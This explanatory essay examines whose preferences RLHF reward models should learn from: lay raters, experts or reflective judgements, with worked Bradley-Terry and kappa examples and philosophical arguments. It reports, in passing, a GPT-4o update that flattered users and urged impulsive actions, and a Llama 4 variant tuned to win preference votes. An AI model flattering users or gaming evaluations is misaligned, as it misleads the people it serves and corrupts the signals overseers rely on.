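# Whose preferences should reward models learn from? Lay raters, expert practitioners and preferences revised on reflection

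## How a reward model learns from raters' choices

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people judge to be good. People compare answers, a second model called the reward model learns to predict which answer they will choose, and the language model then trains to score highly by that prediction. The reward model stands in for these people because it can score far more answers than anyone could pay them to read. OpenAI and Anthropic used this kind of training for ChatGPT and Claude.

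The people who choose are raters (also called annotators or labellers), and each recorded choice is a preference label. These labels are the reward model's main evidence of what a good answer looks like, so it matters who provides them. A lay rater, such as a crowd worker reading a diagnosis or an ordinary user reading a short story, has no training in the answer's field. An expert rater, such as a physician or a published novelist, practises in that field. Some writers would rather have reward models learn from reflective preferences, the ones a person still holds after getting the relevant information, weighing reasons and having the chance to revise a first answer. Writers disagree about which source to use, and part of the dispute depends on how the training works.

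### From a prompt to a chat model

Most people can pick the better of two answers, though hardly anyone could write a rule that scores every possible answer to every question. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats this asymmetry as one of the core reasons preference data works so well. In an early example, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of short film clips of an agent's behaviour and fitted a reward to their choices. Ziegler and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asking raters to pick the best of four summaries or four continuations of a passage from a book. They had found that people struggled to give consistent absolute scores.

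The usual illustration of the full sequence is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues built at OpenAI and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They started from GPT-3, which had learned only to predict the next word of a text. They hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to a range of prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts in all.

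The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, and each pair that isn't tied supplies one preference label. To build the reward model, the researchers replaced the last layer of a language model so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and answer instead of predicting the next word.

In the last step, the chat model answers another set of prompts, about 31,000 in this case, and no human labels the answers. The reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chat model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty keeps the chat model close to its starting version, since the reward model's scores are reliable only for text that resembles what the raters saw. Developers can then collect new comparisons on the improved model and repeat the process.

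Much of a rater's judgment never reaches the reward model. Some companies let raters say how strongly they prefer an answer, on a scale of up to eight points, but Lambert notes that training still reduces this to a choice of one answer over the other. The model also does not receive the rater's reasons or identity. The preferred answer may still be a bad one, since the rater only judged it better than the alternative.

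The method matters most where no program can check the answer. In mathematics, a developer can generate the pairs automatically by matching a correct solution with an incorrect one. For advice, explanation or fiction, someone has to judge which response is better.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

The link between scores and choices is a formula from 1952, the Bradley-Terry model. Let r(A) and r(B) be the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The probability that a rater chooses A over B is the logistic function of the difference:

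P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the two rewards are equal, the probability of choosing A is 50%. A gap of 1 in favour of A gives 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Adding 10 to every reward changes nothing, because the probability depends only on the gap. Conversely, if raters choose A with probability p, the gap that fits their choices is ln(p / (1 − p)), the log odds of choosing A.

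Training adjusts the reward model's internal weights so that its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. As Lambert sets it out, each pair contributes a loss of −ln P(chosen over rejected), and training lowers the average loss. The loss is 0.31 if the model scores the chosen answer 1 point above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it 1 point below. Suppose a hundred raters see the same pair and sixty choose A. The average loss is lowest when the model scores A higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41, so how often people choose an answer determines how far ahead the model places it. In practice most pairs get a single label, and the model has to estimate these frequencies from many similar pairs.

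The formula assumes that each answer has one true score, which raters judge with some error. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a rater responds at random 10% of the time. These assumptions are reasonable for tired raters who basically agree, but they fit less well when two groups of raters want different things.

### Two groups of raters, one score

Suppose that, for one prompt, lay raters choose answer A over answer B 60% of the time, while experts choose A 15% of the time. If lay raters supply 80% of the labels, the pooled share for A is 0.8 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.15, or 51%. A reward model trained on the pooled labels would score A higher by ln(0.51/0.49), about 0.04. A model trained on lay labels alone would score A higher by 0.41, and one trained on expert labels alone would score B higher by 1.73. The pooled model scores the two answers almost equally, which matches neither group's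 preferences.

| Share of labels from experts | Pooled choice of A | Learned gap (positive favours A) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 0.41 |
| 10% | 55.5% | 0.22 |
| 20% | 51% | 0.04 |
| 30% | 46.5% | −0.14 |
| 50% | 37.5% | −0.51 |
| 100% | 15% | −1.73 |

B overtakes A once experts supply more than about 22% of the labels. The experts' share depends on whom the developer hired and how many pairs each person labeled, not on the training procedure.

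The later training can enlarge the effect of a 0.04 gap. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, point out that when the pressure towards high reward is strong, a small gap between two answers can move a large amount of probability. In an idealised version of that final step, the odds of A against B are multiplied by e raised to the power of the gap times the strength of the pressure. If a chat model starts out giving A and B equally often, A rises to 60% of answers at a strength of 10. At a strength of 100 it rises to 98%, so the model hardly ever gives B, the experts' answer, even though the raters were nearly tied.

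How the developer combines the labels matters as much as the mixture of raters. If the developer instead fitted a separate reward model to each group and averaged the two gaps with the same 80/20 weights, the result would be 0.8 × 0.41 − 0.2 × 1.73, or about −0.02, which puts B slightly ahead. Averaging the scores gives the experts' larger gap more influence than pooling the choices does. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved a more general result in *Distributional Preference Learning*. When the reward model isn't given information that affects the labels, such as who gave them, standard training ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the other candidates.

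Their example is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid scheme for low-income students. When the company trains the chatbot on customers' feedback, it mentions the grant less. Most users gain slightly, but the students who needed the grant lose a lot.

Halpern and colleagues add that Borda count favours answers that nobody strongly dislikes, so it can rank a bland answer above a distinctive one that some raters love and others dislike. They also note that many developers take a shortcut, a majority vote among raters before training, which discards the split altogether. With a large enough panel, the 51% in the example is recorded as "A".

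The example is simplified, because a reward model also takes the prompt as input. If experts label only medical questions and lay raters label only everyday ones, the model can learn a different standard for each, and the two groups' preferences don't conflict. They can conflict when both groups label the same kind of prompt, as in the open dataset MultiPref. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compared that dataset's crowd workers with its screened experts and found that the two groups often disagreed on individual pairs of responses.

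### Agreement and kappa

Developers can look for a split like this before training by having several people label the same pair, but they often do not. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had a single contractor label most of their comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues sent 5% of their queries to five different people.

Inter-rater agreement is how often different raters give the same answer. The raw percentage misleads, because two people who toss coins will agree half the time on a choice between two answers. The usual correction is kappa:

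κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Cohen's kappa is for two raters, and Fleiss' is for larger groups. Correcting for chance can change a comparison considerably. The researchers on Ziegler's team agreed with each other about 60% of the time when choosing the best of four texts, while Ouyang's contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Guessing gives 25% agreement among four texts, so kappa for Ziegler's team is about 0.47. If chance agreement on a pair is one half, kappa for Ouyang's contractors is about 0.45. Ziegler's team agreed with their hired raters less often than with each other, 38% of the time on the sentiment of a text and 46% on summaries, which gives kappas of roughly 0.17 and 0.28.

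Low agreement between raters can have more than one cause, and a single agreement rate isn't enough to tell which. In the pooled example, two raters drawn at random agree 50% of the time, as they would if they chose by coin toss. But two experts agree 74.5% of the time, two lay raters 52%, and a lay rater and an expert only 43%. Without a record of each rater's group, this split between experts and lay raters would look like noise.

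### What a rater is there to do

Whether disagreement between raters is a problem depends on the raters' role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Under *extension*, raters apply the designers' own judgement to cases that the designers have no time to review, and the designers may overrule them at any time. Under *evidence*, a rater's judgement gives the designers a reason to change their minds, either about a fact or about what some community thinks. Under *authority*, the raters' choice is binding because of who the raters are. They act like a small legislature for the public, and their choice settles the matter even when there is no correct answer. Coyne doubts that a single rater could have this authority, which requires a random or representative group and designers who agree to defer to it.

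Each role calls for a different way of collecting labels.

| Role | Whom to choose | Example of an instruction | How to check the labels | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Against the designers' own labels; by agreement between raters | Majority vote is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | By agreement between raters | Majority vote is defensible |
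| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who read the community well | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | Agreement is the wrong test, since the community itself may be divided | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" | Neither agreement nor the designers' labels | Needs a separate argument about fairness; majority rule is a starting point |

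Under Coyne's scheme, whose judgment should decide between answers A and B depends on how they differ. If they differ over the dose of a medicine, the raters' choices are evidence about a fact, and Coyne would have the developer choose raters who know about medicine. The 80/20 pool is then a hiring mistake that better averaging can't fix. If they differ over whether a word is offensive, the developer wants to know the percentage itself, and 51% is a good estimate if the pool resembles the community. If they differ only in tone, Coyne thinks the designers may choose whichever they like, since it is their product. For politically contested questions, Coyne prefers authority.

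A developer who wants raters to represent the public cannot also remove those who disagree with the developer, because raters in that role need to be independent. Coyne's main recommendation is therefore to split the judgement into separate qualities, such as accuracy, tone and offensiveness, and to run a separate process for each. This seems sensible, though it assumes that everyone can tell beforehand which kind of question they are facing. Much of the dispute over lay and expert raters is about how to classify these questions. For example, people disagree about whether the quality of a short story is something trained writers detect, as physicians detect a wrong dose, or whether it consists in what readers like. Coyne's scheme shows what follows from either answer but does not settle which is right.

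### InstructGPT as extension

Coyne reads InstructGPT as a case of extension, and the published account supports that reading. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model "to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They wrote the instructions and answered contractors' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. To screen applicants, they had candidates flag sensitive text and rank answers, then compared the results with their own. They also marked candidates' written replies to delicate prompts out of 7. The soft cut-offs were 75% agreement with the researchers and an average mark of 6.

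Such a screen removes disagreement with the researchers as well as noise. If the researchers prefer A in the example above, a member of the expert group would match them on such pairs 15% of the time, and would fail the test if such pairs were common in it. There is also little sign that the screen made raters agree more with each other. A second group of contractors, hired from the same vendors without screening, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, slightly more often than the screened group.

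The instructions also changed what contractors put first, from helpfulness to the user when they labelled the training data to truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

The screen tested contractors for sensitivity to harmful content but not for professional knowledge. The researchers told them to skip tasks they lacked the expertise for. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, most were under 35, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and more than a third had a master's degree. The paper denies that researchers, contractors or customers are the right source of preferences, and claims only to show that the method can align a model to a particular group.

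### The raters of 2026

The workforce has grown a great deal since then. In September 2026 the technology news site 404 Media published two reports based on internal documents and accounts from anonymous workers. One of them, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), describes hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations without the usernames, summarise what the user wanted, then rate and criticise several possible replies. Their instructions discourage flattery and replies that make the chatbot sound human. According to *Le conversazioni con ChatGPT non sono segrete*, Punto Informatico's Italian account of the same material, each task involves four replies. The contractor lists at least three points on which the replies meet or miss the behaviour expected of the model, scores each reply from 1 to 7, and justifies the choice in writing. One worker in North America reported earning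 more than $50 an hour. Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media that it also uses human review.

Many of these people come through Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to train AI models. Mercor told 404 Media that its contractors are "hired for their expertise and judgement", which suggests that their ratings serve as evidence. Scoring replies against the behaviour that OpenAI expects is closer to extension, so the same worker may be doing both jobs without anyone having said which takes priority when they conflict.

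Raters may also do the job badly. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, found that companies working for OpenAI had dismissed several contractors for using a chatbot to do the work. According to one internal document, some projects had more than ten thousand contractors. Supervisors look for repetitive wording and suspiciously quick work, and their guidelines forbid AI-detection software on the grounds that it is unreliable. Another contractor, who has worked for various AI companies, admitted to choosing replies at random or deliberately picking the worst one. A handful of anonymous accounts cannot show how common either habit is.

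The Bradley-Terry formula shows how these habits would affect the scores. Random choices pull every percentage towards 50%. If one label in ten were chosen at random, the experts' 85% preference for B would appear as 81.5%, and the gap between the two answers' scores would shrink from 1.73 to 1.48. If one in ten instead came from a rater who deliberately reversed the experts' choices, the preference would appear as 78%, a gap of 1.27. B would still score higher in both cases.

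In a mixed pool, careless labelling by one group can change the winner. If a fifth of the expert labels were random, experts would have to supply about 26% of all labels, rather than 22%, for B to come out ahead. Chatbot-written labels could have a similar effect because they are not random. *Whose Gold?* tested three language models as judges and found that all three agreed more often with the majority of crowd workers than with the majority of experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. An expert who passes the task to a chatbot may therefore return something closer to a lay label.

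## The case for learning from ordinary raters and users

Many people who build and test chat models don't think experts are a better source of preferences than lay raters. If they are right, a label isn't defective because it resembles a lay rater's. The best-known statement of this view comes from LMArena, a website that began as a Berkeley research project called Chatbot Arena. Anyone can enter a prompt there, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the votes are used to produce a public ranking. LMArena holds that "people's preferences are critical to understanding the best models" and tells voters that it is fine for them to disagree. It doesn't pay voters and considers this an advantage, because unpaid voters take part out of interest. Voters also judge answers to their own questions.

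The votes matter to AI companies. LMArena shares some of its data with the companies whose models it tests, to help them improve those models. The Next Web (2026) reported that LMArena's paid evaluation service, launched in September 2025, reached annualized revenue of about $30 million within months.

The case for lay judgement combines separate claims about satisfaction, legitimacy and the limits of expertise, and one can fail while the others stand.

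### User satisfaction as the target

The argument from satisfaction runs:

1. A chat model exists to serve the people who use it.
2. It serves them well when it gives them what they want from an answer.
3. They know what they want better than anyone else does.
4. So the reward model should learn from their judgements.

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, discuss the claim that people know best what is good for them, which is closely related to the claim that users know best. They point out that it requires users to end up better off than they would if experts chose for them. That is plausible where experts share a bias against some group, since its members are unlikely to choose to disadvantage themselves. It is less plausible where people seem to vote against their own interests. The main difficulty for this argument is that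 what people want can differ from what is good for them.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, argue that real users reveal what they want as a conversation goes on, while hired annotators judge isolated prompts in an artificial setting. They sorted the user messages in WildChat, a collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. About 27% of the messages refined a request or commented on the previous answer, and only 1.25% expressed praise. They then had a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, rewrite the unsatisfactory answers using the users' comments, and trained it to prefer the rewrites to the originals. With OpenAI's o3 model as the judge, the trained model beat ChatGPT's original answers 52% of the time, up from 32.5% before training. Ten human participants preferred it to the version without this training 72.6% of the time.

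However, training on the users' comments without a quality filter raised the win rate by only 2.5 points, against 23.4 with one. The filter used existing reward models to discard poor material, such as harmful feedback or feedback that contradicted the user's earlier request. Reward models reflect earlier judgements about good answers, so these users shaped the training only where their feedback met standards set by others.

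The main objection is that users may reward what pleases them over what helps them. The standard example is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had started to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift.

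Before the launch, a small group of users had tried the update and liked it, but some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was "slightly" off. The company sided with the users and later called this the wrong decision. The episode is weaker evidence for expert raters than it appears. OpenAI changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from the thumbs data. The expert testers were also model designers who knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's written account of how its models should behave, well, so their expertise was different from a physician's or a novelist's.

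Defenders of user feedback can reply that OpenAI measured satisfaction badly. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the problem, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight, let users adjust the model's behaviour, and explore broader, democratic feedback on its defaults. These remedies all keep users as the judges, and user feedback was among the signals that alerted OpenAI to the problem within days. But long-term satisfaction is much harder to record than a thumbs-up. Someone who quits a job on a chatbot's encouragement may not regret it for a year, and may never tell the chatbot's maker.

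Presentation also affects votes. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site that works much like LMArena. They estimated how an answer's style was associated with winning, controlling for which model wrote it. If two answers would otherwise split the vote evenly, one with a standard deviation more bold text would win about 53% of the time, and one with a standard deviation more varied vocabulary about 54%. Adjusting for style moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking, but the adjusted ranking matched outside tests of ability no better than the raw one. The researchers also caution that a longer answer may be more complete. We can't tell from these votes whether voters were misled by good formatting or found well-organised answers easier to use.

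Companies can deliberately train models to win these votes. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 on LMArena that it had customised "to optimize for human preference", in the site's words (quoted in Willison, 2025). When Meta later submitted the ordinary version, it did significantly worse, according to The Decoder. Arena voters' standards also rise over time, even when the models they judge stay the same, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026).

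### Contested questions and the public

The argument from representation doesn't depend on users knowing what is good for them. Suppose that an AI assistant refuses to buy meat, or refuses to put an email into gender-sensitive language. Those are Steingrüber and Baum's examples, and they set out what a defender of public control would have to show:

1. Reasonable people disagree about what an AI system should do in such cases, and nobody can prove which side is right.
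2. Whoever sets the system's limits can coerce its users, by restricting what they are free to do.
3. Coercion needs a justification, and the experts cannot offer the justification that they are certainly right.
4. A procedure that gives everyone affected a say can supply one.

On this argument, the public should set the limits, but Steingrüber and Baum find difficulties at every step. An assistant that won't buy meat doesn't coerce people who can easily switch to another assistant or go to the shop, any more than a vegan supermarket does. Coercion becomes a danger when one system is the standard way of doing something, and a government could also address that by keeping several differently trained systems available. Experts might justify their choices in another way, by giving each moral theory a weight and choosing the action with the highest weighted total. The democratic procedure also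 rests on assumptions, such as equal votes, that some of those affected may reject. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that neither experts nor the public may be sufficient alone, and suggest, for instance, that the public could supply the considerations that matter while experts add missing ones or veto some.

A related argument is that the public is more likely to be right. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and they vote independently, a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. A majority of 101 voters is right about 98% of the time if each voter is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. The theorem also applies to experts: a majority of eleven people who are each right 80% of the time is right about 99% of the time. It also assumes that there is a fact to be right about, which is hard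 to reconcile with the claim that nobody can prove who is right.

The practical objection is that the people who label answers are seldom representative of the public. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) argues that "aligned to aggregate preference" in practice means aligned to whichever preferences the annotation budget happened to cover. The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's data were chosen with a screening test, and Chatbot Arena's founders expected their volunteers to be mostly hobbyists and researchers. Outsiders can rarely check who the raters were. Major developers virtually stopped describing their annotators' backgrounds after 2022, according to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), Chalkidis's survey of developers' documentation, which Xu, Santosh and Plank cite in *Position: From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025).

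Xu and colleagues reply that developers could choose raters the way pollsters choose respondents. Developers would define the population, set quotas for each group within it, recruit through several channels to reach people whom one channel would miss, and weight the results to correct any remaining imbalance. Coyne's authority role also requires this kind of sample.

Better sampling would answer the objection, but the argument may not require lay raters. Steingrüber and Baum distinguish choosing an AI system's standards from the technique used to train the system to meet them, and they count RLHF as a technique. Experts could label answers by standards the public chose, just as lay raters could label them by the company's. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) cites a working example, Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI of 2023, in which members of the public helped write the principles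 and a language model applied them to the answers. The resulting chat model performed at least as well as one trained on Anthropic's own principles. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) would go further and give the public a say in a system's objectives and design as well as its data.

### Tone, values and what a reader needs

The last argument is that experts have special authority only on what they were trained in. A cardiologist is trained to know which dose is safe. On this view, that training gives the cardiologist no special standing to say how blunt a stranger would like an answer to be, how much detail the stranger can take in, or how to weigh a longer life against a more comfortable one. A label that expresses the cardiologist's preference on these points should therefore count for no more than anyone else's.

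Expert judgement could even mislead here. Gârbacea (2026) observes in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that experts like technical depth, precise terms and little background, while novices need plain language and connections to what they already know. A physician and a patient, for example, need different explanations of the same diagnosis. If physicians label the data by choosing the answers they would like to read, the reward model will learn to favour answers written for physicians.

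Jin and colleagues' data are partial evidence of what users want. They had a language model summarise the preferences of 5,000 WildChat users from their conversations. Of these users, 60% preferred answers with expert-level knowledge and 24% answers that a beginner could follow. Half wanted full background information and 36% wanted brevity. An expert who writes for other experts would therefore suit many users but not a large minority.

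The same figures support the main objection, which is that some questions have right answers. A user who asks for expert-level knowledge often can't tell whether an answer contains it, so a well-written wrong answer can win the user's vote. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) notes that rankings built from preference votes reward perceived helpfulness and only weakly constrain factual correctness, honesty and safety.

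A defender can accept this and divide the work as Coyne proposes, with specialists judging accuracy and ordinary readers judging tone and fit. This makes the claim much narrower, and it assumes that the two kinds of judgment can be cleanly separated. For example, how frankly to explain a poor prognosis is a matter of tone, but medical schools also teach it.

### Chatbot Arena's check against experts

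This side cites *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) as evidence that ordinary voters judge well. By January 2024 the Chatbot Arena site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. To test the quality of the votes, the researchers drew a random sample of 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models, Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5-Turbo. Two experts then judged the same answers without knowing which model wrote each one, and checked the facts with tools such as search engines. Each comparison took them three to five minutes.

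The crowd agreed with the experts between 72.8% and 83.1% of the time. The experts agreed with each other 89.8% of the time on the Llama battles and 79.4% on the others. Chiang and colleagues concluded that the crowd's votes were of decent quality.

These percentages make the crowd look better than they should, because one model was much stronger than its opponents. GPT-4-Turbo won 76% to 89% of the battles whoever was judging, so two people voting independently would often have agreed by both choosing it. Kappa corrects for this chance agreement, which can be calculated from the win rates. For the crowd and the first expert on the Llama battles, chance agreement is 0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106, or about 75%, which is higher than the agreement observed.

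| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Judges | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Crowd and expert 1 | 72.8% | 75% | −0.07 |
| Llama-2-13B | Crowd and expert 2 | 77.8% | 73% | 0.18 |
| Llama-2-13B | The two experts | 89.8% | 79% | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Crowd and expert 1 | 73.8% | 67% | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | Crowd and expert 2 | 83.1% | 71% | 0.42 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | The two experts | 79.4% | 76% | 0.16 |

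The crowd and the experts agreed on which model was better overall, and a ranking of models needs little more. But a reward model learns from individual pairs of answers, and on those the kappas, which are rough because they ignore ties, indicate mostly modest agreement between the crowd and the experts. In the GPT-3.5 battles, the experts agreed with each other no more than the crowd agreed with them.

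The "experts" were graduate students at Berkeley who read carefully and had time to check facts. The study did not match them to questions in their own fields, so it measured the effect of care more than that of professional training. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the gap between crowd and experts to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors, and disagreement between the experts mainly to prompts with no single right answer. Both explanations are consistent with having specialists check facts and ordinary readers judge the rest. The researchers warned that their data might not reflect specialised uses and that they had not looked at safety.

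*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) still cites the result as showing that Arena votes agree with expert judgement. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* describes a separate ranking that the site launched in November 2025, which uses only the hardest prompts from expert users. Models that score similarly in the general ranking are further apart in this one. The two rankings differ in both prompts and voters, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of expertise. Experiments that give lay and expert raters the same answers are a better test.

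### Personal rewards in place of a pooled one

Gârbacea accepts that a model should satisfy its users but denies that they all want the same thing. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats. A model trained on the pooled labels will learn to be direct and will serve the 40% badly. It will serve someone in the minority on formality, length and style badly on all three. Gârbacea calls the result "preference mediocrity" and compares it to making shoes in one size.

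A developer could instead give the reward model a shared part and a part specific to each user, adjust a small set of the chat model's weights for each person, or put a summary of the user's past preferences in the prompt. Jin and colleagues tried a version of this by giving a reward model a description of each user drawn from past conversations. As rated by the o3 judge, the personalised model's answers suited the user better than ChatGPT's originals 61% of the time, compared with 52.7% for a model trained on the same prompts without the description. Personalisation made little difference to performance on general tests.

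Critics object that if every user gets a different model, nobody can hold the models to a common standard. Gârbacea replies with "bounded personalization", in which style, tone, length and level of expertise may vary from user to user, but factual accuracy and safety stay the same for everyone. Personalisation on value-laden or emotionally charged topics needs safeguards, such as letting users see and correct what the system has inferred about them. This drops the satisfaction argument for questions with right answers and keeps it for choices that mainly affect the person making them.

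Flattery is hard to place within these boundaries. It is partly a matter of tone, which Gârbacea would let each user set, but GPT-4o's flattery also confirmed people's doubts and encouraged rash decisions. Personalised reward models could make flattery worse because they would learn which users enjoy agreement. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations had increased flattery in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. Gârbacea recognises that a system which serves people's current preferences too well may stop them from developing new ones, and proposes requiring models to expose users to differing views. Someone still has to decide how much disagreement a user should hear. Gârbacea would settle such limits by open deliberation, so personalised rewards would still depend on the public procedures that the representation argument calls for.

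## The case for learning from trained practitioners

A patient who asks a chat model about a medicine wants a correct answer, and usually can't tell whether the answer is correct. People who favour expert raters start from this gap between what users want and what they can judge. They think it exists in many fields and covers more than facts, since a lay reader may also miss a flaw in a legal argument or a weakness in a short story. Their argument runs:

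1. Only people with training can recognise some of the qualities that make an answer good.
2. A reward model cannot learn a quality that its raters do not recognise.
3. So where such qualities matter, trained people should supply the labels.

Philosophers defended versions of the first premise long before chat models existed. The second premise is a claim about statistics and is only partly true.

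### Hume, Mill and MacIntyre on qualified judges

David Hume argues in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) that some people have better taste than others, even though beauty is a feeling in the mind and not a property of things. He takes seriously the objection that a feeling can't be mistaken, which would make everyone's taste equally good. But he doubts that anyone really treats all tastes as equal, since nobody pays attention to a reader who ranks the minor poet John Ogilby alongside Milton. He thinks works have qualities naturally suited to please, and that some people notice these qualities better than others. He illustrates this with a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from the same barrel. Both call it good, but one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. People laugh at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong.

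According to Hume, a newcomer to an art has only a confused impression of it, which practice makes clearer. Even a practised judge should go over a work more than once, because a first reading comes with "a flutter or hurry of thought" and showy work pleases at first but soon loses its appeal. A good judge has also compared many works, since a crude painting will delight someone who has seen nothing better. Few people combine this experience with good sense, fine perception and freedom from prejudice, and Hume's standard of taste is their joint verdict. By these requirements, even a distinguished novelist is a poor judge when choosing between two stories after one quick reading.

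In the second chapter of *Utilitarianism*, John Stuart Mill argues that the more valuable of two pleasures is the one that all or almost all people who have experienced both decidedly prefer. If these people disagree, the majority among them decides. A fool may prefer his own life to that of Socrates, but he has experienced only his own.

Mill's test does not require a professional qualification. Someone who has lived with diabetes for twenty years may pass it as a judge of advice on living with the condition, while a newly qualified doctor may not. Coyne makes a similar point about harm, drawing on the philosophical view that people outside a situation often cannot anticipate how a decision will hurt those in it.

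Alasdair MacIntyre's account is the most demanding of the three. *The Nature of the Virtues* (1981), an excerpt from his book *After Virtue*, defines a practice as a complex cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence, through which people achieve goods that belong to that activity. Chess, farming, physics and medicine are practices, but planting turnips is not. MacIntyre imagines paying a child in candy to play chess. A child who plays only for candy has every reason to cheat. In time the child may come to value the analytical skill and strategic imagination that chess requires, and cheating would then defeat the child's own purpose. Candy is an external good, like money or fame, because there are other ways to get it. The skill is an internal good, which people can get only from chess or a game very like it.

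MacIntyre holds that people learn to recognise a practice's internal goods only by taking part: "Those who lack the relevant experience are incompetent thereby as judges of internal goods." He thinks beginners must first accept that the practice's standards are better than their own. Listeners who won't admit that they can't judge Bartók's last quartets will never learn to appreciate them. But he allows that people who don't paint can become competent judges of painting if they are willing to learn systematically what painters have to teach. On that view, an experienced editor could label fiction without having published any.

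If MacIntyre is right, lay raters can't judge some qualities at all, whereas on Hume's account they only judge them less well. However, MacIntyre's argument applies to only some of the requests people make of chat models. Rewording an email or converting a recipe to metric units is closer to planting turnips than to farming. The candy example also suggests that expertise isn't enough. An expert who labels answers only for the hourly rate is in the child's position and has no reason to avoid cheating if the supervisor won't notice. Some of the contractors OpenAI's suppliers dismissed for doing their work with chatbots may have known the standards of their field well.

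### What a reward model learns when raters miss an error

Whether the second premise is true depends on how raters choose when they miss an error. Suppose a patient asks about a dose, and one of two answers is well formatted but gives the wrong dose. One lay rater in ten notices the mistake and chooses the correct answer. If the other nine choose at random, the correct answer gets 55% of the labels, and by the Bradley-Terry formula the reward model scores it higher by ln(55/45), or about 0.20. In this case the premise is false, because the reward model favors the correct answer even though most raters missed the error.

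Now suppose that the raters who miss the error choose the wrong answer 60% of the time because it is better formatted. The wrong answer then gets 54% of the labels and scores 0.16 higher. Hiring more raters of the same kind would only make this estimate more precise. The correct answer would score higher only if more than one rater in six noticed the error. So the premise holds when raters who miss a quality tend to favour something else, and it can fail when their mistakes are random.

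Reward models can also outperform the people who label their data. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025), a survey of research on reward models and automatic measures of text quality, reports that both already judge better than non-expert raters in many cases. This counts against the premise that a reward model is only as good as its raters, but it also supports hiring experts, because Gehrmann concludes that in these cases only the highest-quality labels can improve the models further. Gehrmann also cites a finding that reinforcement learning may produce errors that people find increasingly hard to detect. If so, a smaller share of lay raters will notice a wrong dose in a medical answer as chat models improve.

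### Checkable correctness and the standards of a practice

In Hume's wine story, two tasters detect leather and iron, and emptying the barrel reveals a key on a leather strap. Hume remarks that their palates would have been equally good if nobody had emptied it, but that the bystanders would have been harder to convince. Experts who spot a wrong dose or an invented legal citation can also be proved right, because someone can look it up. If novelists agree that a story is badly paced, there may be nothing to look up, and their agreement is most of the evidence.

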